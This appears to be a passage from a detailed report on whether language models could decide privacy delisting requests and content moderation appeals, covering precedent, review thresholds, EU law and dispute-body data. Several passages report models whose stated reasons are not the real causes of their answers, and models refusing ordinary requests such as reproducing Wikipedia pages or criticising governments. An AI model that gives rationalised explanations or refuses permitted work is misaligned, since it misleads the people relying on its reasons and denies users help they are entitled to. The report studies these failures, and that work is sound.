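The 97% is less impressive than it looks. The test counted an outcome as correct if it matched what the argument rules produce from the right factors, which favours the method that runs those rules. With all ten factors present, every past case is relevant, so the models can skip the hardest step, picking out the relevant ones. With six, only about one past case in 16 is relevant, and the language models tended to accept irrelevant ones. Even for relevant cases, they extracted the factors correctly only about 80% of the time. The applications were also invented.

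A regulator that has already coded its 300 rulings would avoid much of this trouble, because the model would only need to code each new request. But the coding could still hide the real reason for a decision. If the model reads two letters that are identical except for the name, and codes Nowak as still trading but Newman as retired, the difference in names has determined the outcome before the calculation begins. The regulator should therefore run the name swap on the coding too. Mistakes are easier to spot at this stage, because an official can compare "still trading" with the letter.

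The model can then turn the calculation into readable prose. Arunkumar V recommends building explanations from the procedure that made the decision. When three small models received every reason for a refusal, an average of 95% of their explanations covered enough of the reasons for the applicant to reverse the decision. But the program can't use a fact that has no factor, so unusual requests should go to an official.

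### Human judges also rationalise

Defenders of AI decisions can reply that judges' stated reasons are not always the real ones either, and the evidence supports this. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judging, describes US courts that list up to thirteen factors but appear to rely on two, and bail judges who claim to weigh many factors but mostly follow the prosecutor. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) cites research on asylum decisions in which approving one applicant made approval of the next less likely, an influence that a judge would be unlikely to give as a reason.

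Appeals do little to show whether a judge's stated reasons are the real ones. An appeal court can check whether the judge applied the right test, answered the main arguments and had evidence for the stated facts. A dissenting judge, who has heard the same case, can point out a factor the majority left out. But both examine whether the reasons justify the result. If a judge disliked Nowak's name and wrote a sound judgment about public interest, an appeal court would probably uphold it. Such a bias shows up only in statistics on many cases, and many rulings never reach an appeal court.

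The reply therefore answers anyone who would reject AI decisions merely because the stated reasons might not be the real ones, but a regulator should still test those reasons. In minutes, a regulator can have a model decide Nowak's case again under another name, which wouldn't work with a judge, who would remember the case. A hidden bias in a model also affects every request it handles, whereas a judge's bias affects only the cases assigned to that judge.

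Stated reasons have some value even when they aren't the real ones, if they constrain later decisions. Under the reason model of precedent, a court's stated reason binds it in later cases, whatever its private motive was. A language model's stated reasons constrain its later decisions only if the regulator stores them as precedent and checks new decisions against them.

### Whether rulings teach reasons or style

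Judges usually write their published reasons after they have reached a decision, so a model trained to imitate those reasons may learn to defend an outcome without learning to choose one.

*JPO* (2026) trained a system to predict criminal judgments. A language model wrote explanations for the training, and it saw both the facts and the real judgment. Early explanations started from the outcome and argued backwards. When *JPO* required the model to reason forward from the facts, the trained system predicted sentences better and responded more reliably to changes in the facts. To test how it responded to such changes, lawyers edited one decisive fact in each of 500 cases, such as the quantity of drugs, so that the outcome should change.

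Training on outcomes alone does not ensure that a model's stated reasons are the real ones. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can make a model more accurate without making its answers depend on its reasoning. On some tasks, cutting the reasoning short left the answer essentially unchanged, so the answer was in effect fixed before the model wrote any reasoning. These were general reasoning tasks, and answers to harder legal cases might depend more on the written steps.

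In content moderation, models that refused to reproduce Wikipedia pages sometimes cited legal risk, although Dai and colleagues doubt that such pages create much liability. They treat these explanations as language the models learned to use when refusing, rather than as the causes of the refusals. A well-written explanation is not a safeguard, since Raina and colleagues found almost no link between the quality of a model's legal reasoning and the accuracy of its predictions.

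Models can be trained directly to give their real reasons. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained models to predict whether a hint would change an answer, and found that they needed explicit training on this task to describe their decision rules faithfully. A regulator could collect similar data by editing its requests and recording which edits change the model's decisions. It would need to keep some kinds of edit out of training, because the model might learn to say when a name affected its decision without becoming candid about anything else.

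The regulator can also test whether a model learns how to decide from the reasons in its rulings. It could fine-tune one copy of the model on 180 rulings with their real reasons, and another on the same rulings with the reasons shuffled among cases that had the same outcome. Both copies would be trained on the same facts, outcomes and legal phrases, but only the first would be trained on reasons that fit the facts. Officials would then edit a decisive fact in each of the 60 rulings reserved for choosing a method, for example by making the plumber a bus driver. If the first copy changes its decision correctly much more often, it has learned something from the reasons about how to decide. If the copies do equally well, the regulator has no evidence that the model learned more than style from them.

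## Choosing which cases people must decide

A model that passed all of these tests would still get some requests wrong, so the regulator has to choose how much of the work to give it and which requests an official must decide.

In the most limited role, the model only sorts requests. It puts the plumber's in a queue for old convictions, and an official reads the file and decides. A model that summarises has more influence, because an official who reads two paragraphs instead of forty pages won't learn about the repaid deposits if the summary leaves them out. A model can also recommend an outcome and draft the reasons for an official to approve or change. With more authority, it can decide the case itself, and a refusal stands unless the plumber appeals to a person. In the most extensive role, the model's decision is final.

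Appeals protect the two sides of a delisting dispute unequally. If the model wrongly refuses the plumber's request, he can appeal, but searchers won't appeal against a wrongful removal they don't know about. A regulator that relied on appeals would mostly correct wrongful refusals, and if it adjusted the model to reduce appeals, the model would grant too many requests.

### When a model should abstain

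Abstention is a system's refusal to decide a case, which then goes to a person. Several conditions can trigger it.

| Trigger | How a program can detect it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | The model's probability for its answer is below a set level | Mistakes the model makes confidently |
| No close precedent | No ruling forces the outcome, and none is similar enough to retrieve | A request that resembles a ruling but differs on the decisive fact |
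| Conflicting precedents | Past rulings force both outcomes, or their votes nearly tie | Conflicts that crude coding hides |
| Unstable answers | Repeated runs or rewordings produce different outcomes | A bias that affects every run |
| Severe consequences | The request is on a list, such as those where the applicant reports threats | Harm the applicant doesn't mention |

The last trigger applies regardless of the model's confidence. The others are based on signs of a likely mistake, and all of them could miss the refusal of Marek Nowak, because the model refused him 19 times out of 20 and so would seem both confident and consistent. To catch such cases, the regulator could run every request a second time under another name and send it to an official if the outcome changes.

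Measuring confidence is also difficult. When a language model writes that it is "95% sure", that figure is generated text like the rest of its answer. Agreement between repeated runs is also a poor measure, since Claude 3.5 was right on barely half of the split appeals where it gave the same answer every time. Developers could instead train a separate program to predict whether officials would disagree about a request. Koshy and colleagues cite a proof that this is more accurate than inferring disagreement from the probabilities of a program that predicts the outcome. But the training requires several opinions on each request, which few regulators have.

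Abstention also affects the set of precedents. If officials see only the requests that the model passes on, all their new rulings will concern difficult or unusual cases, and the regulator will have no new evidence about the easy ones. The regulator should therefore also send officials a random sample of the requests that the model could have decided, perhaps one in 20, without showing them the model's answers.

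### The review threshold

Suppose the model has a probability p of deciding a request correctly, an error costs C, and a human review costs R. If the reviewer never makes mistakes, the model should decide only when its expected cost of error is below the cost of the review:

(1 − p) × C < R, which means p > 1 − R/C

If an error costs 50 times as much as a review, a request should skip review only when the model's answer is more than 98% likely to be right. At exactly 98%, the model would make 12 errors in 600 requests. Those errors would cost as much as reviewing all 600, so the regulator would save nothing.

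Officials' mistakes lower the threshold. If officials are wrong with probability h, a review costs R + hC on average, so the model needs only p > 1 − h − R/C. If they are wrong 10% of the time, the threshold falls from 98% to 88%. A regulator should be careful with this argument, because officials are probably wrong less often on the easy requests where the model is confident. If they are wrong on 1% of those, the threshold is 97%.

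The cost of review should also include delay. If the plumber loses work while he waits for an official, reviewing his request might cost twice the official's salary for the time it takes. An error would then cost as much as 25 reviews instead of 50, and the threshold would be 96%.

One kind of error can also be worse than the other. A regulator might decide that a wrongful refusal is as bad as 50 human reviews and a wrongful removal as bad as 20. The model must then be 98% sure before refusing a request but only 95% sure before granting one. Choosing these ratios means deciding how much privacy matters compared with access, which no experiment can settle. The regulator would therefore be balancing the two rights before the model had read any requests, so it should publish the figures and have someone with authority approve them.

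### Why 300 rulings cannot establish 98%

The threshold is useful only if the model's confidence is calibrated, meaning that 98% of the decisions it makes with 98% confidence are right.

Suppose the model is at least 98% confident about 40 of the regulator's 60 final test requests, and gets all 40 right. If its true error rate on such requests were 7.2%, it would still have a 5% chance of getting all 40 right (0.928⁴⁰ = 0.05). The test therefore can't rule out an error rate of up to about 7%. At that rate, the model should decide only when one error is less bad than having people review about 14 requests.

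To rule out an error rate above 2% by the same standard, the regulator would need 149 confident decisions with no mistakes (0.98¹⁴⁹ = 0.049), or 236 with one. If the model is confident about two thirds of requests, 149 confident decisions would take about 224 test cases, leaving 76 of the 300 rulings for everything else. Even a model that is right 99% of the time would usually fail the test with no mistakes allowed, because it has a 78% chance of making at least one in 149 decisions.

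The officials' own mistakes make the test even harder. If each official is right 90% of the time, the majority of three independent officials is right 97% of the time, just short of the threshold. Five officials per request would raise this to 99.1%. Officials may do better on easy requests, but the regulator can find out only by having several of them decide the same requests.

Running the model on new requests without using its decisions would supply more cases, but the evidence would apply only to that version of the model, because an update could change how accurate its confidence is. Until the regulator has enough cases, it should limit the model to sorting and summarising, or to decisions where a mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse.

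### People who review AI advice

Passing a request to an official helps only if the official is willing and able to disagree with the model. From 2014, job centres in Poland used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups that qualified for different kinds of help. Clerks could overrule the program, but AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, reported in 2019 that clerks had questioned fewer than one in 100 of its results. The low rate suggests that clerks deferred to the program, but it could also mean that the program was usually right or that clerks had no time to check.

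Experiments can separate these explanations. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc reported three in 2023, with more than 2,800 participants in the Netherlands, including 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In one experiment, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about someone's group, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. If officials behaved the same way, they would be least likely to correct the model when it wrongly refused someone like Nowak. The civil servants did not show this pattern, but they took part soon after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm, which may have made them more careful.

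A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gave the court an algorithm's risk assessment in some bail cases and not in others. Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues found in 2025 that the assessments did not significantly improve the accuracy of decisions about cash bail. They also found that the algorithm alone did worse than the judge, so human review had some value there.

These studies tested scores and predictions, but current language models can write a page of persuasive reasons. Those reasons could make officials more deferential or give them more to check. A regulator can measure the effect by adding deliberately wrong drafts to test files. If officials decide 90% of those files correctly without a draft but only 60% with a wrong one, the wrong drafts are misleading them.

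It can also have officials record a provisional decision before they see the model's. Venire, the 2024 tool that recommends panels to Reddit moderators, used a similar precaution. In the strict version that Koshy and colleagues showed to moderators, a case stayed in the queue until a set number had voted, and moderators couldn't see each other's votes until they had cast their own. But they could click a button to see how the model expected the team to react, which might influence their votes just as much.

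Moderators who tried Venire found its recommendations useful, especially for helping newcomers recognise controversial cases. These moderators came from other communities and were applying an unfamiliar rule, so their feedback is better evidence about training new moderators than about helping experienced ones.

### What EU law requires

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. A regulator's refusal of the plumber would almost certainly have legal effects,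 so a model could issue it alone only if a law authorised this or he explicitly consented.

Adding an official's signature may not be enough, because the human involvement has to be meaningful (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it in deciding whether to sign a contract. By the same logic, a recommendation that officials almost always follow could count as the decision, so the evidence on deference matters legally as well as practically.

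The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The member states' first compromise draft appeared to drop that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that welcomed the removal. The member states agreed their position on the whole package in October 2026, but negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament agrees its own, as White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The existing Article 22 remains in force.

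The EU's AI Act adds requirements, including record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight, for systems it classes as high-risk. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits and stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much. The high-risk categories include migration and the administration of justice.

These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because technical standards were lacking. A system already in use by then has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one technical standard that is ready.

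The justice category covers systems that help judicial authorities interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, along with similar systems for alternative dispute resolution. According to the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a program that finds similar past decisions and suggests text for the new one is high-risk, but a search engine that looks up rulings by keyword is not. The distinction depends on whether the program chooses precedents by analysing the facts of the case, as the retrieval methods for the plumber's request would. But his regulator is probably not a judicial authority, so its system might not be classified as high-risk, although an identical one in the court that hears his appeal would be.

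For asylum, the AI Act Service Desk's *Migration, asylum and border control management* classes a system as high-risk if it gives examiners signals about how plausible an applicant's story is. Transcription, neutral summaries and checks for missing documents can be exempt, as can sorting by objective criteria if the system doesn't assess the claim or choose its procedural track. In both categories, duties generally begin when a model evaluates the case rather than only organising the file.

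### The dispute over delegation

People who favour delegating more decisions can point to problems with human decisions, such as the disagreement among US immigration judges and the long wait for an asylum hearing. A right protects people less if they can exercise it only after years of waiting, before a randomly assigned judge. A model could answer the plumber the same day, and the regulator could test it in ways it could not test a judge.

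*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to think that models could learn this kind of judgment from cases. A common-law judge looks for the pattern in earlier decisions and extends it to the new case, much as a model extends patterns from its training data. Sometimes several patterns fit equally well, and the judge must choose between them by appealing to justice, policy or principle. Caputo argues that AI developers face the same problem when they try to give models human values, and that they could learn from how courts use rules and cases together.

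The essay draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that judges can agree on an outcome without agreeing on a theory that explains it. Three officials might all grant the plumber's request, one because he has reformed, another because the report is old and the third because the fine was small. A model could learn from their ruling even though they could never have agreed on a written rule.

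This is a good argument for training on cases, but not for letting a model decide alone. Caputo also acknowledges that anyone with the power to decide may use that power against the public's wishes. And the comparison with judges is loose, because a judge must follow precedent or explain why it doesn't apply, whereas training data only makes some answers more likely.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to judgment themselves. The official who refuses the plumber might one day want a search engine to remove a result about them, and knows what losing would mean. A model will never be in that position, so by this argument it should not replace the official even if it is more accurate.

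Delegation is defensible for requests that past rulings clearly settle, provided someone has checked how the model codes the facts. Officials have already done the balancing for those requests, and the model only applies it. Defenders of delegation could add that the plumber might prefer a correct answer today to an official's sympathy next year. But a few hundred rulings may leave many requests unsettled, and for those an official should choose between privacy and access and answer for the choice.

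Critics also worry that precedent can entrench past injustice, since a model may learn officials' old prejudices along with their rulings. Human judges inherit bad precedents too, but lawyers can eventually persuade them to abandon one by arguing that the old ruling was wrong or that the new case is different. If the model's decision is final whenever old rulings seem to settle a request, nobody with the power to change those rulings will hear such arguments. Applicants therefore need a way to ask a person to reconsider the precedent itself, even when the model has applied it correctly.

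## Use in content moderation appeals

Social media users in the EU can already appeal decisions about their posts to dispute bodies, which issue thousands of rulings a year. Many of those rulings would be poor training data because they were issued without anyone looking at the post.

### One photo's route through the system

In 2025, Facebook removed a nude by a Czech photographer who had blurred both nipples to comply with the platform's rules. The dispute is one of the case studies in Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026*. The conflict was between artistic expression and the protection of people who might not want to see the picture or might be too young to see it.

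The EU's Digital Services Act governs what happens after a removal like this. Article 17 requires the platform to send the user a statement of reasons, including the facts and rule it relied on and whether it used automation. Article 20 lets the user complain to the platform free of charge. Software may make the first decision alone, but qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, which the platform can't make "solely on the basis of automated means". A model could still recommend an outcome at this stage, but staff might approve nearly everything it recommends.

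Article 21 lets users take the dispute to a certified outside body, and the photographer chose Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin. The centre asks the platform for the post and decides whether the platform followed its own policies, interpreted with reference to human rights. It recommended that Meta, Facebook's owner, restore the photo but show it only to adults. Such rulings aren't binding, but Meta complied in March 2026, three months after the photographer submitted the dispute.

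A training set that recorded this case only as "overturned" would lose the age restriction, and a model might learn that the photo was suitable for everyone.

Platforms must also apply their terms proportionately and respect users' fundamental rights. Vargas Penagos (2024) reports in *ChatGPT, can you solve the content moderation dilemma?* that critics object to this because it leaves private companies to balance the rights and relies on users to complain.

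### How appeals differ from first decisions

Appeal reviewers see only decisions that someone has contested, many of which are wrong, while moderators making first decisions see mostly harmless posts. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) cites European Commission figures from a review of the Digital Services Act's first two years. Users appealed about 165 million decisions to the platforms, which reversed about 30% of them. Outside bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025.

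These figures cover only decisions that users chose to contest, so they are not error rates for moderation in general. Someone who knowingly broke a rule may not bother to appeal, and someone who expects the platform to ignore them may not either.

Appeals can also add facts that the first review lacked. For example, a moderator may see a slur and not know that the person posting it was condemning its use. In February 2024, Meta received more than 7 million appeals over removals under its hateful conduct rules, and 80% of the users who appealed added context, according to the Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*.

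The European Commission was less satisfied with Meta's system, preliminarily finding in October 2025 that users could not explain their appeals or supply evidence. This is hard to reconcile with the board's account, unless Meta mostly offered a choice of set explanations, such as satire. Under commitments that the Commission made binding on 30 November 2026, Meta has four months to add a text box and let EU users attach up to three files (The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026)). Appeals from spring 2027 will therefore include information that older appeals lack, and a model trained on the older appeals may not learn how to use it.

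There is some evidence that context mainly helps people whose posts were wrongly removed. Vargas Penagos describes an experiment by Kumar and colleagues in which extra context corrected 35% of GPT-3.5's mistakes on Reddit comments. It cut wrongful flags by 40% but cut missed violations by only 6%. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so current models may need less extra context.

Successful appeals may also take more work to decide. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026) examined 27 e-commerce appeals, of which 19 succeeded. The successful ones took an average of 4.9 investigative steps, such as checking a record, while the others took 2.0. The sample is small and comes from a different kind of dispute, but it suggests a model that reads only the post and the rule will miss some good appeals.

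### The Oversight Board's rulings as training data

The photographer could also have appealed to Meta's Oversight Board, but it selects only a tiny share of the appeals it receives. Meta must follow the board's ruling on a post, and that ruling can guide later cases without binding them. The board's case numbers for 2026 had reached at least 40, though five of those belong to a single decision about slurs used in a positive way. The board has therefore probably published decisions in the low hundreds since it began in January 2021, and far fewer concern any one policy. By late 2023, only 15 had been about hate speech.

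The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* describes three types of ruling. Standard decisions examine a case in depth and include recommendations. Expedited decisions deal with urgent cases, normally within 30 days. Summary decisions are shorter and cover cases where Meta changed its mind after the board had selected the post. A model trained on all three types could therefore learn that a short ruling means Meta's original decision was wrong. Developers should train and test on summary decisions separately, or leave them out.

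The board's reasons for its decisions are the most valuable part of this training set. The board assesses Meta's decisions against the company's policies, values and human rights commitments, using much the same questions as the proportionality test. It has found, for example, that Meta's policy on dangerous organisations was too unclear for users to know what they could post.

Sometimes a post breaks Meta's rules but should stay up. For example, Meta's Oversight Board restored a post showing the assassination of a Mexican mayoral candidate under an exception for newsworthy content. Developers should record whether a post broke the rules separately from whether it should stay up. Otherwise, a model trained on the decision could learn that Meta's rules allow such images, when the board balanced the rule against the public's interest in the news.

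The board's rulings also change the rules. During the 2022 protests in Iran, Meta removed posts containing the slogan "marg bar Khamenei", which can mean "death to Khamenei" or "down with Khamenei". The board found that protesters were using it as political rhetoric, and Meta began allowing it. A model trained on Meta's earlier decisions would have kept removing the slogan.

*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) uses this kind of limitation to argue that AI "can only look backward", so moderation also needs human deliberation and appeals. The argument is strong against a model that imitates past moderators but weaker against one given the human rights criteria and the protesters' explanation, because that model might also have flagged a problem with Meta's rule, though someone would still need the authority to change it.

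The main drawback of the board's decisions, as with other published rulings, is that few concern the routine disputes that make up most appeals.

### Appeals Centre Europe and the other dispute bodies

Dispute bodies handle more ordinary cases. Regulators in eight EU countries have certified nine of them, according to Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, and about 12,400 were eligible. By the end of March it had made 10,285 decisions:

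| Type of dispute | All decisions | Decisions after review | Reviewed decisions that went against the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed posts | Nearly 1,800 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Posts left up | More than 3,200 | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspended accounts | Roughly 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Total | 10,285 | 2,907 | 59% |

In the other 7,378 cases, the platform didn't provide the content, so the centre ruled for the user by default, which it can do after waiting 30 days. The centre reviewed many more cases about posts still online because it can often see those posts through the user's link. Platforms rarely sent what it needed to review a suspension.

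Appeals Centre Europe overturned 1,714 decisions after review and upheld 1,193, so the platforms lost 59% of these cases. Including the defaults would raise this to 88%. In its first report, in 2025, the centre combined the two kinds of ruling and announced that more than 75% of its decisions had gone against the platform. MLex's *Most content-moderation decisions were overturned by EU appeals body, report finds* (2025) repeated the figure without separating the defaults.

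User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of all concluded cases, but in 72.1% of those it reviewed on the substance. In 35.8% of completed cases, the platform reversed itself early in the process. Eder and Russo, who work for User Rights, see these early reversals as an efficient remedy, but they are less useful as training labels because a platform may reverse a decision to save time. The early reversal rate ranged from about 2% at one platform to more than half at another, which probably reflects company policy as much as the quality of the original decisions.

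The bodies also don't all apply the same standard. Appeals Centre Europe applies platforms' policies and excludes disputes about whether content is illegal, while User Rights refers to substantive legal review. A developer who combined their rulings would need to record the standard used in each ruling.

### Why defaults would corrupt the labels

A default ruling records that the platform failed to cooperate. If a training set labels it "the user was right", the model learns something false about the post.

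About 98% of the centre's rulings on suspended accounts favoured the user, nearly all of them by default. A model that always sided with the user would match about 98% of these rulings, but only 35% of those where someone had seen the content. A model given the platform's name and the type of dispute could learn to predict which companies send their files.

Removing the defaults solves this problem but leaves a selective set of cases. Platforms may find some kinds of content easier to supply than others, or be more willing to defend some decisions. According to the Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026), the centre requested more than 850 items from Google in the year to September 2026 and received two. A model trained on reviewed cases would learn almost nothing from disputes about removed YouTube videos.

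The remaining cases also over-represent certain kinds of posts and certain complainants. About half of the 2,907 reviewed cases concerned alleged hate speech that a platform had left up. Three campaign groups, in Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, brought more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases, over a third. The centre agreed with the Slovak group in 84% of its cases and with the Polish group in 64%. If one group's complaints appeared in both the training and test data, a model could score well by recognising the group's style or the kinds of posts it usually reports.

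The mix of cases is changing too. In the year to September 2026, the centre received 43,000 disputes and overturned 74% of the decisions it could review, up from 59%. Scams became its largest policy area between April and September, and platforms had broken their own rules in 86% of more than 1,000 cases about suspected scams left online (EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026)). Scams could therefore explain much of the rise in the overturn rate, even if the centre and the platforms judged other posts as before.

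### The Colombian police cartoon

A wrong label does the most damage when software applies it to new posts. Meta keeps databases, called Media Matching Service banks, of images that its reviewers have found to break the rules, and its software automatically removes matching images. A reviewer mistakenly added to one of these banks a political cartoon that showed Colombian police officers beating a man with batons.

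The software then removed the cartoon when other people posted it. The Oversight Board, which ruled on the case in 2022, found that 215 people had appealed and 98% of them had won. Yet Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the board took up the case. Each successful appeal restored only one post, so the software went on removing others, and the posts of people who didn't appeal stayed down.

Meta could have caught the mistake much earlier. If 30% of appeals normally succeed, as in the Commission's figures, the chance that five independent appeals all succeed is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. Five successful appeals in a row against the same entry would have been a good reason to recheck it. In a bank of 10,000 entries with five appeals each, chance alone would trigger only about 24 unnecessary checks. Meta has since introduced a way to detect such spikes.

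The matching bank's mistake affected copies of one cartoon, but a model that retrieves past rulings might apply a bad precedent to any drawing of police violence. Better precedents could outweigh the bad one, unless the system's own decisions enter the library, as they can in CaseLaw, and repeat the mistake. Fine-tuning makes the error harder to undo because there is no single entry to delete.

A dispute body that uses retrieval should log which rulings influenced each decision. If an appeal shows that one of those rulings was wrong, staff can correct it and reopen the other decisions that relied on it, including those that nobody appealed.

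### Tests on appeal rulings

Suzor and Nelson (2024) came closest to a direct test in *GPT4 v the Oversight Board*. They gave GPT-4 Meta's hate speech policies and the facts of the Oversight Board's cases, then compared its answers with the board's decisions. On the project's website, they report that GPT-4's answers matched 13 of the 15 hate speech decisions issued by late 2023. Suzor is a member of the board.

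A score of 13 out of 15 is weak evidence that a model could decide new appeals. The researchers refined their prompts on the same decisions and held none back for testing. They also planned to add some of the model's failed answers to the prompt as examples. With so few cases, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 60% to 98%. The published results don't compare the model with a baseline that always picks the most common outcome.

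The facts may also have revealed some of the answers. The researchers didn't have the original posts, so they shortened the board's public summaries and tried to remove its interpretation. *Existing 'toxicity' metrics and content moderators*, a page on the same website, acknowledges that they couldn't always do this, because the board sometimes described only the parts of a post it considered important. For one video, they had ChatGPT write a plausible transcript from the board's description.

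In later runs with other models, scores depended heavily on the method. With one prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 88% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 72%. With a method called a "mix of 8 experts", Claude's score fell to 78% and Gemini's rose to 80%. These models are now old, but newer models' scores could also depend on the method.

Vargas Penagos tried something similar with statements from ten European Court of Human Rights judgments on freedom of expression, to see what kinds of answers ChatGPT gave rather than to measure its accuracy. A court's ruling isn't always the right answer for a platform, since a post that doesn't justify a prison sentence may still break the platform's rules.

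No published experiment appears to have trained a model on rulings by the board or a dispute body and then tested it on later rulings.

The Oversight Board's first evaluation of language models, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (July 2026), examined whether models would criticise governments and leaders. The ten models were more than twice as likely to refuse when the government was repressive, according to The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech*. A model that won't write such criticism might also judge a dissident's post too harshly, but the evaluation didn't test this. A dispute body could test for it by changing the government named in an appealed post and checking whether the model's decision changes, provided the difference between the countries doesn't matter under the policy.

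### What first-decision results can show

Most moderation experiments, including ModerationBench and Case Law Grounding, test first decisions. They can show whether a model interprets a policy correctly, or whether precedents help it apply one. They can also rule out poor models, since a model that misses obvious threats shouldn't decide appeals about veiled ones. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems on the same hate speech and found inconsistencies between them, so the choice of model can also affect who wins an appeal.

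But a high score on first decisions is a poor guide to accuracy on appeals, because it combines easy and hard cases. *Content moderation by LLM* (Huang, 2025) raises this problem about accuracy figures in general. Suppose 95% of posts are easy, and a model gets 99% of those right but only 60% of the hard ones. Its overall accuracy is 97%. If 90% of appeals concern hard posts, its accuracy on appeals is 64%.

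The result could be worse if the same model made the first decision. It will usually repeat its mistake when it rereads the post under the same policy, and an appeal should correct such mistakes. This risk is growing as platforms automate more. Meta has announced plans to use more advanced AI models in moderation. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, who co-chair the Oversight Board, welcome the potential benefits but warn that AI still struggles with sarcasm and coded language. They want Meta to publish its test results.

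Appeals Centre Europe could run the missing test with its own case files. It would exclude default decisions and hold back the newest reviewed cases for testing. Near-identical posts would all go in either the training data or the test data, as would all complaints from the same campaign group. The model would receive the original post, the platform's reasons and the user's explanation, but nothing written after the ruling. The centre should report results separately for removed posts and posts left up, because a model that is too strict would do well on posts left up, which are the much larger group.

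For hate speech, the model would have to beat a high baseline. In the year to March 2026, the centre reviewed 1,510 disputes about hate speech posts and found that 1,048 of the posts broke the rules. Platforms had left up 1,006 of these and rightly removed the other 42. A program that called every post hate speech would have been right 69% of the time, but it would have rejected every appeal against a removal, including the 35 that should have succeeded. If the model beats this baseline on both the posts left up and the posts removed, the centre could let it recommend outcomes to reviewers, and have it abstain when the platform hasn't sent the post.

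## Use in delisting requests

If a search engine grants the plumber's request, it removes the link to the 2006 report from the results of searches on his name. The report stays on the newspaper's website, and someone who searches for "boiler deposits fine" can still find it. Under a 2019 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, the search engine has to remove the link only on its versions for EU countries, but it must also discourage people in the EU from reaching the link through other versions.

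Delisting is milder than deleting an article or removing a name from it. The European Court of Human Rights adjusts its criteria to the measure at issue, so a ruling that a newspaper can keep a name in its archive doesn't settle whether a search for that name can lead to the article.

### How the law developed from Google Spain

The Court of Justice established the right to delisting in *Google Spain* (2014), after Spain's data protection agency ordered Google to remove a man's details from its results. The judges reasoned that a search on someone's name assembles a profile of that person, which can intrude on privacy more than the original page does. A search engine may therefore have to remove links even to lawful pages if the information is inadequate, irrelevant, no longer relevant or excessive.

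The court held that the person's rights generally outweigh searchers' interest in the information. Searchers' interest can prevail if the information is not very private or the public has a strong interest in it, for example because the person has a role in public life. Strasbourg judges start from equal respect for both rights, so a model trained on their judgments could learn the wrong starting point for delisting.

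Critics accused the court of neglecting free expression. Gumzej (2021) notes in *'The Right to Be Forgotten' and the Sui Generis Controller* that the judges did not cite the article of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights that protects free expression, and that they corrected this in *GC and Others* (2019).

*GC and Others* also set a stricter test for sensitive data, under which a search engine can keep a link only if it is strictly necessary for searchers' freedom of information. The ruling added an outcome between delisting and refusal. When a page reports an early stage of a criminal case that has since moved on, a search engine that can keep the link must still rearrange the results so that pages showing the current legal position come first. A training set would need a separate label for this outcome.

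In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled on a delisting request from two investment managers who disputed the accuracy of articles about them. Someone making such a request must show that a significant part of the page is manifestly inaccurate, but doesn't need a judgment against the publisher. Once they show this, free expression no longer counts in the balance and the search engine must delist the page. If the inaccuracy isn't obvious, the search engine can refuse until a court rules. The Court did not require search engines to investigate such disputes themselves, because the burden might lead them to delist almost every disputed page to avoid the work.

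Publishers can also have duties. In *Biancardi v. Italy* (2021), an editor left an article about a criminal case searchable by the names of those involved for eight months after they asked him to remove it. Italian courts made him pay each of them €5,000, and the Strasbourg court accepted the penalty. In *Hurbain*, the court went further and allowed an order to change the archived article itself. Its criteria include the person's conduct since the events and the article's present interest, both of which also matter in delisting.

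### Which facts a model would have

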